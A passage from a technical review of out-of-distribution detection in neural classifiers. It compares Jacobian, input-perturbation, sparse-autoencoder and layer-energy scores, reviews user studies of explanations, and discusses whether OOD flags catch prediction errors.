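They tested this by reducing three of the tasks to two classes each, which made them easier. BLOOD's AUROC fell in five of the six comparisons. The largest drop was for ELECTRA on patents, from 97% to 72%, while the softmax baseline rose from 79% to 93%. With only two patent classes, BLOOD's AUROC also had a standard deviation of 16 points across training runs. An easy task leaves fewer ambiguous ID texts, so low confidence becomes a better sign of an OOD input.

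BLOOD also did much worse on near-OOD texts. When half of the newsgroup topics served as ID data and the other half as OOD data, its AUROC was 62% with both models. The softmax baseline reached 69% with RoBERTa and 63% with ELECTRA.

In a test of covariate shift, models that had learned sentiment from film reviews classified Yelp reviews of businesses. BLOOD did better than every other method, with an AUROC of 63% for RoBERTa and 59% for ELECTRA, but it still missed about nine in ten Yelp reviews. Those misses would do little harm, since a reviewer would have had little to correct. Both models classified the Yelp reviews more accurately than the film reviews, perhaps because the Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues.

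On images, the score sometimes ranked out-of-distribution inputs as more normal than in-distribution ones. Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the last-step version had an AUROC between 89% and 99.6% on images of house numbers and photographs of bean plants from a crop-disease dataset. They also trained two ResNets, which are convolutional networks, from scratch. In six of the eight tests on the ResNets, the AUROC was within about half a point of 50%. A linear last step would explain this, because a linear map has the same Jacobian for every input.

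The other two tests do not fit that explanation. The smaller ResNet had an AUROC on bean plants of 14% after training on CIFAR-10 and 24% after training on CIFAR-100, so the unfamiliar images usually had the smoother last step. As with effective rank, whether unfamiliar images score higher or lower depends on the network. Averaging over all layers worked much better for the ResNets, with AUROCs between 78% and 87%. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that networks trained from scratch do more of their learning in the lower layers.

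### Nudging the input

A post on the forum LessWrong, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution*, proposes a simpler test that also needs only the model. Change the input slightly, and see how far the activations in a middle layer turn. With $a(x)$ for those activations and $\delta$ for the nudge, the score is the cosine similarity

$$s_{\text{nudge}}(x) = \frac{a(x)^\top a(x + \delta)}{\lVert a(x) \rVert \, \lVert a(x + \delta) \rVert}.$$

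The similarity is 1 if the activations keep their direction, and it falls as they turn. If a nudge moves them from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The post's author treats a *higher* similarity as a sign of an unfamiliar input, so the nudge should turn an OOD input's activations less than an ID input's.

The author argues that a network has limited room to represent its inputs and discards information that doesn't matter for the questions it was trained to answer. A ReLU unit, for instance, erases the differences between negative numbers. The author expects the network to give more room to the kinds of input it was trained on and to compress other regions, leaving them "pinched". Two slightly different inputs from a pinched region would have almost the same activations.

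The evidence in the post is four images. Some are ordinary photographs, and others are photographs with scribbles added in an image editor. The author counts the scribbled ones as OOD because the training set would not have contained any. One commenter thought the difference between the first two images was small, and that four images were too few to judge by. The author replied that readers could run the code on their own pictures, and said that another user had reproduced the effect in language models.

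The same commenter asked why the method should work, since activations might change quickly in some parts of the training distribution and slowly in others. The author answered with the pinching argument, which gives a reason to expect a difference on average. However, an ordinary photograph in a region where activations change slowly would still get a false flag.

Other commenters pointed to existing detectors, including some that use gradients. They also suggested training an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and measuring what it fails to reproduce. The author objected that most of these methods require a dataset, labels or a classifier with a softmax output. The nudge requires none of these and works on any part of a network.

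Jelenić and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to produce a sharper reaction under BLOOD, while the forum author expects them to produce a weaker reaction to the nudge. Both are plausible. A good classifier should ignore small irrelevant changes to a familiar photograph, which favours a smooth response, but it also has to tell similar familiar photographs apart, which favours a sensitive one.

Cosine similarity also ignores changes in scale, which a Jacobian would register. If a nudge doubles every activation, from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the cosine similarity stays at 1. BLOOD starts from the activations of one layer, while the nudge starts from the raw input and includes the effect of every layer up to the one it measures. BLOOD's prediction has far more evidence behind it, but mostly from fine-tuned transformers. The reversed results on bean plants came from a convolutional network, the same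 broad type as in the forum post.

EleutherAI, a research group, tested a related method that adds random noise to a network's weights instead of its input. The group measured how much noise was needed to change the network's behaviour on given data, expecting unusual behaviour to break down with less noise. The measure was not competitive with other methods at detecting anomalous inputs.

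## Scores from sparse features that a reviewer can read

If a detector flags an image because its Topological Uncertainty is 2.12, the reviewer learns that the image is unusual for the network, but not what is unusual about it. An unfamiliar object, an odd background and a faulty camera could all produce the same score, and each calls for a different response. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry observed in *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (2023) that researchers had done little to explain why a model treats an input as OOD. The activations are no easier to read, because a common vision transformer summarises an image in 768 numbers at each layer, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

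A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a hidden layer's activations as a list of active features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as whiskers or a blue background, so a reviewer can tell from the strongest few what the network detected.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes the list

An SAE is a small second network. Engineers train it on the activations of ID inputs and leave the classifier unchanged. Its encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a code $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder tries to rebuild $a$ from the code:

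$$z = \text{top}_k\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b.$$

Training adjusts the weights and biases to bring $\hat{a}$ close to $a$. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one sparse feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results.

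The top-$k$ step keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. With $k = 2$, for example, (0.3, 2.0, 0.1, 1.2) becomes (0, 2.0, 0, 1.2). Makhzani and Frey used this method on images in 2013, according to *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Other SAEs have no fixed $k$ and instead penalise the total strength of the features. The number of active features then varies from input to input, and one could use it to measure feature complexity.

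With a top-$k$ SAE, the number of active features is useless as a score because it is $k$ for both a plain blue square and a crowded street. A detector has to look at which features are active and how strongly. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) built their detector on top-$k$ SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and they list the fixed number among its limitations because some images need fewer features than others.

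### SAID step by step

Their detector, SAID (Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Detection), works as follows.

1. Choose several layers of the classifier and train one SAE on each, using the ID training images.
2. Encode every training image, and average the codes of each class $c$ at each layer $l$ to get $\mu_{c,l}$.
3. For a new input, take the class $\hat{c}$ that the classifier predicts, and encode the input's activations at each layer to get $z_l$.
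4. Compute the cosine similarity between $z_l$ and the average code of the predicted class.
5. Average the similarities over the set of layers $\mathcal{L}$ and subtract the result from one:
$$s_{\text{SAID}}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{z_l^\top \mu_{\hat{c},l}}{\lVert z_l \rVert \, \lVert \mu_{\hat{c},l} \rVert}.$$
6. Flag the input if the score exceeds the threshold.

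Karmacharya and colleagues leave out the subtraction, so in their version a lower value means a more unfamiliar input.

Suppose the cat-dog classifier has an SAE with $k = 2$ and four features: pointed ears, whiskers, fur and blue background. The average code for cats is (3, 2, 1, 0), which can have more than two active features because different cats activate different pairs. A new photograph of a cat has the code (4, 2, 0, 0), and its similarity to the average is $16/(\sqrt{20}\sqrt{14}) \approx 0.96$. An airplane that the classifier also labels "cat" has the code (1, 0, 0, 3), perhaps because its tail fin looks a little like an ear. Its similarity is $3/(\sqrt{10}\sqrt{14}) \approx 0.25$. With only this layer, the cat's score is 0.04 and the airplane's is 0.75. Both images have two active features, but a reviewer can see that the airplane's strongest one is a blue background, which cats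 normally lack.

A single average represents a varied class poorly. Suppose half the photographs in a class activate features 1 and 2 equally, and the other half activate features 3 and 4. The average code is spread evenly over all four features, and every photograph has a similarity of only 0.71 to it. Such a class will produce more false flags than a uniform one.

### Results on ImageNet

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on two ImageNet classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and the convolutional ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC in percent. The last column gives results for one of the simplest scores, the largest logit with its sign reversed.

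| OOD images | ViT: SAID | ViT: Mahalanobis | ResNet-50: SAID | ResNet-50: largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (classes close to ImageNet's) | 72.6 | 71.3 | 64.3 | 72.5 |
| NINCO (objects outside ImageNet) | 87.3 | 86.4 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 96.4 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| OpenImage-O (varied objects) | 92.9 | 92.3 | 87.5 | 89.2 |
| Textures | 95.3 | 89.3 | 97.6 | 88.4 |
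| MNIST (digits) | 98.6 | 93.8 | 99.8 | 96.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 98.2 | 93.4 | 99.6 | 86.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 98.1 | 92.6 | 97.6 | 93.1 |
| Average | 92.4 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 87.2 |

On the vision transformer, SAID missed 26.4% of OOD images on average, compared with 35.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. Almost all of the gain in AUROC comes from the last four datasets, which hardly resemble ImageNet photographs. On the first four, SAID's AUROC is at most 1.3 points higher.

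SAID's advantage nearly disappears on ResNet-50. ViM, a score that combines the logits with the part of the activations outside their main directions, had an average AUROC of 89.3%. It missed 29.3% of OOD images, slightly fewer than SAID's 30.5%. On SSB-Hard, the hardest near-OOD set, using the largest logit as the score beat SAID by eight points.

Some of the gain on the vision transformer comes from using more layers, which other scores can also do. Adding intermediate layers raised SAID's AUROC on every dataset, but it raised the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC more. SAID still performed better overall and needs less storage, since it keeps one average code per class and layer instead of a large set of training activations. The extra layers sometimes made a variant of the Mahalanobis distance perform worse.

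The best layer depends on the kind of shift, much as it did for the detectors that use ordinary activations. Early layers did best on textures and on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. Karmacharya and colleagues plotted the codes and found that corrupted images were separate from clean ones at layers 4 and 7, where they also clustered by type of corruption, but largely overlapped with clean ones in the last layer. The last layer did best on NINCO and on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in forms such as drawings and sculptures. SAID weights all layers equally instead of selecting them by entropy. Other weightings helped with particular shifts, but choosing one requires knowing the shift in advance.

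### The shape of the active features

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) also puts a top-$k$ SAE on a vision transformer, but only on the last layer. The SAE has 7,680 features and keeps the 128 largest activations. In the paper's experiments, each ImageNet class had its own set of core features, and unrelated classes shared almost none. OOD images activated the core features of whatever class the network assigned them to. For instance, iNaturalist pictures that the network labelled as plant pots activated the plant-pot features and barely activated the rosehip features. A reviewer who sees a list of the active features may therefore find the wrong label convincing.

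ID images activated a few core features very strongly, while OOD images had a weaker and flatter activation profile. Flatness is a form of feature complexity that can vary even when the number of active features is fixed, and here unfamiliar inputs have more of it. However, Oh and colleagues plotted averages over many images. The average would also be flat if each image had a steep profile but on different features, so the plots do not establish that individual OOD images have flat profiles.

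Their score compares proportions. Take the predicted class's core features (the 15% that are strongest on average), and scale both the input's strengths and the class's average strengths on them to sum to one. With $P$ for the input's shares and $Q$ for the class's, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$s_{\text{EPD}}(x) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

and a higher value means a more unfamiliar input. If a class has the shares (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), an input with the same shares scores 0, and a flatter input with (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) scores 0.17. The scaling discards the overall weakness of OOD activations. It also ignores everything outside the core features, so an input that is mostly active elsewhere can pass if its few core activations have the right proportions.

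The two papers report conflicting results for cosine similarity. Karmacharya and colleagues found it the best measure overall, but when Oh and colleagues tried it on their codes, it missed 57.5% of OOD images, compared with 41.0% for the divergence and 44.8% for ordinary distance. The two groups' SAEs differ in size, sparsity and layers, and neither paper explains the conflict.

The two papers share five OOD datasets, the first five in the table above. The next table gives averages over these datasets for ViT-B/16, in percent. The plain Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same AUROC in both papers (87.1% and 87.2%), so the results should be roughly comparable.

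| Score | AUROC | Missed OOD images (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.1 | 44.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations scaled to length one | 88.7 | 39.5 |
| Divergence of Oh and colleagues | 87.3 | 41.0 |
| SAID | 88.9 | 38.8 |

If the activations are first scaled to length one, which takes one line of code, the Mahalanobis distance detects out-of-distribution inputs as well as SAID and better than the divergence. Karmacharya and colleagues did not include this version in their comparison. So on standard benchmarks, the case for sparse features depends more on whether a person can read them than on better detection.

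### Naming the features

SAID uses GPT-5.5, a model that takes both images and text, to name its sparse features. For each feature, Karmacharya and colleagues collect the 25 ID training images that activate it most strongly and ask the model what the images have in common. The prompt they print shows a grid of nine images with their activation strengths, so the model may have been given fewer than 25. They ask for a one-sentence summary and include sample answers such as "white and brown dogs" and "vibrant yellow and orange colors." Features in later layers tended to get more abstract names.

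A feature's name describes the images that activate it most strongly, but an OOD input may activate it only moderately and for some other reason. In the example above, the list would show the airplane's tail fin as "pointed ears." The images used for naming are also all ID, so no name describes anything the training data lacked.

The list is also too long for a reviewer to read. The SAEs for the vision transformer have 2,048 features and keep 128 or 384 of them at each layer. Detection improved as the number kept, $k$, increased, and levelled off only at around 448, so keeping few enough to read would make detection worse. Karmacharya and colleagues look only at the three strongest features per layer. Those three may not have caused the flag, since a low cosine similarity can also come from expected features that are missing, such as whiskers in the airplane example.

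To test the names, they took 200 ID images from 40 classes, 200 images with semantic shift and 200 with covariate shift. GPT-5.5 judged whether the names of each image's three strongest features in each layer fitted the image. They report the share of names that fit and the share of layers where at least one of the three fits. The share of names that fit was higher for ID images than for either kind of OOD image, and the gap was larger in later layers.

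The test is lenient because the model is told to reject a name only if it clearly does not describe the image or refers to something absent, and because a layer passes if at least one of its three names is accepted. If each name had an independent 40% chance of being accepted, 78% of layers would pass. Vague names also pass easily, and the same model wrote the names and judged them.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test, in which a feature's name has to predict where the feature is active. They divide images into patches and caption each patch. A language model proposes an explanation from the captions and activation strengths for five images. The explanation is then given to a language model, which predicts the strengths on five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between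 the predicted and true strengths. A vague name scores badly because it fits active and inactive patches alike. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score in a user study. They also found that the usual measures of SAE quality, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, did not correlate with the score or with one another, so a sparse and accurate SAE may still have features that nobody can name.

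### Whether people can read the features

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features on people, collecting 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The features came from the last layer of six vision transformers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps of where it responds, and a synthetic image made to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in their own words.

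Participants scored 86 at locating the features of a ViT-B trained with class labels, where chance is 50. They did less well at describing the features. Their descriptions had an average similarity of 0.273 to the image regions that activate the feature, where chance is 0.19 and the highest value observed is about 0.35. Features that respond to a small, definite part of an image were easier to understand than those spread across a scene.

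Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They felt surest about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but scored only 71 at locating them, the lowest of the six. Oh and colleagues' detector also worked best on DINOv2, with an average AUROC of 89.2%. The comparison is loose because the two teams trained different SAEs, but good detection evidently does not require features that people understand. These results all concern ordinary ImageNet pictures, and Colin and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge a flag.

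### Whether explanations improve decisions

No published user study appears to have tested whether explanations help people judge OOD flags. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, call such a study the "ultimate way" to evaluate explanations, but they did not run one. They argue that people can check an explanation of a class label against their own idea of the class, but need a sense of the whole training distribution to judge an OOD flag, which is hard to get from a few examples.

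Their own method explains an existing detector by learning a set of concepts, or directions in activation space, from ID images and a separate set of OOD images. The reviewer sees a bar chart of the input's concept scores next to the usual scores for the predicted class. For images that the classifier labels as dolphins, the important concepts include dolphin-like skin and the wavy surface of the sea. Unlike SAID's list of the strongest features, the chart shows missing features as well as unexpected ones.

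Choi and colleagues check whether the concepts account for the detector's decisions by rebuilding the activations from the concept scores and running the detector again. Their measure, detection completeness, is the fraction of the detector's AUROC above 50% that remains. If AUROC falls from 90% to 80%, completeness is $30/40 = 0.75$. This check is less necessary for SAID because it computes its score directly from the sparse features.

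The closest user study concerns defects in manufactured products. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) trained a network called CONVAD to predict named concepts, such as "hole" or "uneven tone", and base its verdict mainly on them. They compared it with two detectors whose explanations are sentences written by a language model. Thirty-two graduate students and researchers gave 582 responses. For each image, they saw the verdict and the explanation, then said whether the verdict looked correct and whether the explanation helped.

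An explanation counted as effective if the participant found it at least partly helpful and judged the verdict correctly. It counted as misleading if the participant found it helpful but judged the verdict incorrectly.

| Detector | Effective | Misleading | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONVAD (named concepts) | 73.5% | 3.1% | 23.5% |
| Anomaly-OV (sentences) | 60.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| AnomalyGPT (sentences) | 33.2% | 18.4% | 48.4% |

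These differences may partly reflect the detectors' accuracy. If a participant trusts every verdict and likes every explanation, the "effective" rate equals the detector's accuracy, and Stropeni and colleagues did not match the three detectors on accuracy. The detectors also mostly explained different images, and Anomaly-OV had no heatmaps. Participants rated CONVAD and Anomaly-OV about equally helpful. Nobody judged verdicts without an explanation, so the study cannot show whether named concepts are better than a score alone.

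A list of feature names may not help reviewers judge flags better. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports large randomised experiments in which people made decisions with a model's help, on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Interactive explanations did not improve the joint decisions and may have reinforced people's biases, although people tended to find the model's help more useful. The experiments concerned the model's predictions rather than flags, but feature names could easily make a reviewer feel helped in the same way without improving their judgement.

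Reviewers can also judge a flagged input without feature names. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) proposes showing them the training images closest to the input in activation space, some from the predicted class and some from other classes. For the airplane, the reviewer would see the cats and dogs with the most similar activations. No model names the features, so none can be mislabeled, but the reviewer has to work out what the images have in common.

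## Where complexity-based flags go wrong

A reviewer can only correct the classifier on inputs that the detector flags. Engineers know that large distance scores are suspicious, but somebody has to decide whether to flag high or low feature complexity, and there is research to support either choice.

### Simpler or more complex

OOD activations often cluster around one point, which suggests that a network responds to unfamiliar inputs more simply. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace this to the way training moves activations. While the weights are still random, the activations of all inputs lie close together. Training then moves the activations of an input $x$ at the rate

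$$\frac{d\phi(x)}{dt} = -\sum_m \Theta(x, x_m)\, g_m,$$

where $g_m$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations of training input $x_m$. The factor $\Theta(x, x_m)$ is large when weight changes that affect $x_m$ also affect $x$. If an input resembles none of the training inputs, every $\Theta$ is small and its activations stay near the starting point.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a similar pattern in network outputs. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, usually close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, that guess would be 50% each. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become overconfident far from the training data, but their proof concerns inputs scaled up without limit. Pixel values have a limited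 range, so both results can be true.

Generative models also point towards simplicity. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, ask why these models give simple unfamiliar images a high likelihood but never generate them. Probability is density times volume, so a very thin region can be extremely dense and still hold almost no probability. They illustrate this with two bell-shaped clouds in three dimensions, which have width $\sigma$ in some directions and a much smaller width $\varepsilon$ in the others. The volume of a cloud is proportional to

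$$\varepsilon^3 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\text{LID}},$$

where LID is the number of wide directions. Let $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. An ID cloud with two wide directions has a volume of $10^{-3}$, and an OOD cloud with one has a volume of $10^{-6}$. If the model gives the ID cloud 99% of the probability and the OOD cloud 1%, their densities are 990 and 10,000. The OOD cloud is ten times as dense, although the model would generate only one image in a hundred from it. Low dimension is therefore the warning sign in this setting.

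In classifiers, high LID usually counts as suspicious. *SupLID* (Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) looks for unexpected objects in road scenes. It divides each image into small patches of similar pixels and compares them with a reference set of the training patches with the lowest LID in each class. In its examples, LID picked out parts of objects that the classifier's energy score had missed, but often failed to cover the whole object. The method therefore uses LID to adjust the energy score and doesn't rely on LID alone.

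The table lists the main findings on direction, including those from earlier sections.

| Measure | Network | Unfamiliar inputs | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the point where noise images gather (Huang and colleagues) | Classifiers | Closer to the point | Simpler |
| Largest singular value (Song and colleagues) | ImageNet classifier | Dominated by one direction | Simpler |
| LID in a generative model (Kamkari and colleagues) | Flows and diffusion models | Lower | Simpler |
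| LID from neighbour distances (Ma and colleagues; Udayangani and colleagues) | Classifiers and segmentation networks | Higher | More complex |
| Jacobian between layers (Jelenić and colleagues) | Fine-tuned transformers | Rougher | More complex |
| Strengths of core sparse features (Oh and colleagues) | Vision transformers | Flatter | More complex |

Many of these findings are compatible because they describe different things. The two LID rows, for example, list very different measurements under the same name. Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension of the region that a generative model has learned around an image, while the other two groups compare distances from an input to training activations.

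But even on a single measure, OOD inputs can score higher than familiar inputs in one case and lower in another. On a small ResNet, Jelenić and colleagues' score was lower for unfamiliar bean plants than for familiar images. Guglielmo and Masana found a similar reversal within one network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, when they applied the energy formula to the activations of every layer. Some of the layers that separated ID from OOD inputs well gave OOD inputs lower energy, the opposite of what happens at the logits. They report the direction that worked for each layer, but an engineer without labelled OOD inputs could not have known which direction to use.

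### Setting a threshold at both ends

Suppose a network's ID images have effective ranks between 4 and 8, while flat colours fall below 3 and densely patterned images above 10. A threshold that flags everything above 8 catches the patterned images but accepts all the flat ones. If the OOD inputs are split evenly between the two kinds, the AUROC is exactly 50%, even though a lower and an upper threshold together would separate OOD from ID perfectly.

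The obvious fix is to flag values above or below the training range. GRAM, a detector that Sastry and Oore introduced in 2020, does this at each layer. It computes how strongly each pair of channels activates together and records the lowest and highest values over the training images of each class. An input's score depends on how far its values fall outside the ranges for its predicted class. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ranked 21 detectors on 56 versions of one ImageNet network that differed only in their training. GRAM's average rank was 6.5, not far behind the best detector's 5.2, and its results varied little between versions. GRAM also uses many layers, so the two-sided check may explain only part of its performance.

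Checking both sides misses more OOD inputs than checking one side when all the OOD inputs lie on that side. Suppose ID scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean 2 and the same spread. A single upper threshold that passes 95% of ID inputs is at 1.64 and misses 36% of OOD inputs. Allowing 2.5% false flags at each end instead moves the upper threshold to 1.96, which misses 48%.

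A range check also misses OOD inputs whose complexity falls inside the range. The features of a fox on grass probably have about the same effective rank as those of a dog on grass. If the training data consist of very plain images and very busy ones, an image of medium complexity could be unlike all of them and still fall inside the range.

Measuring the distance to the nearest training values would fix this last problem. Guglielmo and Masana tried this by collecting an input's energies at all layers into one vector and measuring the distance to its nearest neighbours among the training vectors. Unusually high and unusually low energies then both count as unfamiliar, so the score doesn't depend on choosing a direction. On CIFAR-10, however, it did worse than the simpler energy of the logits, with an AUROC of 85.1% for near OOD and 89.0% for far OOD, compared with 87.6% and 91.2%.

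Kamkari and colleagues accept an image only if its likelihood and its LID are both above their thresholds. The likelihood threshold catches complex unfamiliar images, and the LID threshold catches simple ones that receive high likelihood.

A reviewer can't tell from the score what kind of input set off the flag. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), several detectors separated CIFAR-10 from other inputs well, but the scores of different kinds of OOD input overlapped heavily. Adversarial and flipped CIFAR-10 images scored closest to normal, while butterflies and handwritten digits scored as more novel. A classifier trained to recognise the kind of OOD input from its scores did much worse at that task than the detectors did at separating in-distribution from OOD inputs.

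### Atypical is not the same as OOD

Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which applies whatever the direction. A hidden-layer score measures how atypical an input's activations are, which may have little to do with whether the input comes from a different distribution.

One of their examples uses numbers on a line. ID inputs follow a bell curve around 0, OOD inputs follow one around 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The evidence that a number $x$ is OOD is the ratio of the two densities,

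$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} = e^{2x - 2}.$$

At $x = 3$ the ratio is about 55, so the number is probably OOD if the two kinds are about equally common. At $x = -3$ the ratio is about 0.0003, so the number is almost certainly ID. The two numbers are equally atypical of the ID data, so a two-sided detector would flag both. An engineer can avoid wrongly flagging $x = -3$ only by knowing where the OOD inputs lie.

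Li and colleagues then measured how much of the error in real detectors comes from the activations themselves. They trained an "oracle" on the penultimate-layer activations of four ImageNet classifiers. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both ID and OOD activations, an advantage no real detector has. On held-out examples from the harder datasets, it still could not clearly separate the two groups. With the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was below 95%.

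They call this remaining error irreducible, but that is too strong because the oracle is linear. A curved boundary might separate activations that a flat one cannot, so the best possible detector may do somewhat better. It is still striking that labelled OOD examples were not enough to remove the error.

Errors also arise because most directions in activation space are irrelevant to a given kind of OOD input. Suppose a layer has 100 independent directions, and OOD inputs differ from ID inputs by three standard deviations in one of them. The Mahalanobis distance along that direction alone has an AUROC of about 97%. Using all 100 directions lowers the AUROC to about 67%, because random variation in the other 99 obscures the difference.

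To estimate the size of this effect, Li and colleagues used both ID and OOD activations to find the main directions of variation, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, and for the vision transformers it nearly closed the gap to the oracle. But the choice of directions did not transfer between OOD datasets. In one transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and iNaturalist images.

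The clearest failure is in a small network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When Li and colleagues showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their activations almost completely overlapped.

Adding an "anything else" class helps only if the examples in it resemble the inputs the network later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

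Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no method of learning a detector from ID data always succeeds, even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap. If a gap of known width $\tau$ separates them, a detector can accept any input within $\tau$ of some training input and flag the rest. This rule never misses an OOD input, and its false flags become rare as the training set grows, although there may be no way to say in advance how much data it needs. The rule resembles the nearest-neighbour score, and the experiment with dogs shows how this can fail in practice, because a classifier can close the gap between two kinds of image by mapping both to the same activations.

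### Whether earlier layers escape the objection

The experiments by Li and colleagues use penultimate layers, while many of the detectors in this report use earlier ones. Since networks lose information with depth, the features in an early layer of the three-class network probably still differ between dogs and cats. Those features also reflect many other differences between inputs, and ID data alone is not enough to determine which will matter. Using earlier layers should therefore reduce the first source of error but may worsen the second.

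The same reasoning applies to effective rank. A ResNet's penultimate layer holds each channel's average over the whole image, which discards the spatial arrangement that effective rank describes. The oracle's failures therefore do not prove that effective rank would fail.

Guglielmo and Masana provide the best evidence on how much earlier layers could help. For each type of OOD data, they used the true labels to find the hidden layer whose energy worked best. The table compares the AUROC of that layer's energy, in percent, with the AUROC of the ordinary logit energy.

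| Network and training data | Near OOD: logits | Near OOD: best hidden layer | Far OOD: logits | Far OOD: best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.6 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 96.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.9 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 86.1 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | 82.5 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 76.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9 | 79.0 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | 65.2 | 85.2 | 81.7 | 94.5 |
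| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 62.9 | 74.1 | 78.7 | 88.4 |

The gains on the last two networks are large, so their hidden layers clearly hold information that the logits have lost. But the comparison favors the hidden layers, because the layer and the direction were both chosen using the answers. Even with that advantage, the best hidden layer was nine points worse than the logits on near OOD for CIFAR-100, and almost 15 points worse on far OOD for ImageNet-200.

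Methods that choose layers from ID data alone can also improve detection, as *MM++* did on ImageNet. How much they help depends on the network. Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested combinations of layers in several families of vision model. Detection improved steadily as more layers were combined in the smaller CLIP models, but hardly changed in vision transformers trained with class labels. They found that CLIP's layers hold quite different information but often predict the same class, so averaging their confidences helps. In the label-trained transformers, the early layers gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so they added little. The best combinations also differed between ID datasets.

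The multi-layer results answer part of the objection by showing that a detector can do better than the penultimate layer alone allows. But a combination of layers still measures only how atypical or uncertain the network's response is, and one kind of OOD input may stand out at a layer where another kind looks normal.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

People who deploy a classifier often care more about whether its answer is right than about where the input came from. The cat-dog classifier may label a badly blurred dog correctly and label a sharp, ordinary photograph of a dog as a cat. A good OOD detector might flag the blurred image and pass the sharp one, so a reviewer whose job is to correct mistakes would not be shown the mistake.

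Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested this on skin photographs and breast ultrasound scans. They trained networks on images without artefacts and used 250 skin photographs with rulers and 228 scans with written annotations as OOD inputs. They measured how well each of 16 scores detected the artefacts and how well it predicted wrong diagnoses. The table gives AUROC in percent for two of the scores. They computed the Mahalanobis distance at an early layer, where such artefacts are easiest to detect.

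| Score and network | Skin: finds rulers | Skin: predicts errors | Breast: finds annotations | Breast: predicts errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, ResNet-18 | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet-18 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 52.7 |
| Softmax confidence, VGG-16 | 51.9 | 62.0 | 52.4 | 62.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance, VGG-16 | 72.5 | 57.8 | 72.5 | 52.2 |

The Mahalanobis distance was far better at finding artefacts but worse at predicting errors, though only slightly worse for ResNet-18 on skin. On the ultrasound scans, it predicted errors little better than chance. Anthony and Kamnitsas report that it also predicted errors comparatively badly when they used other layers.

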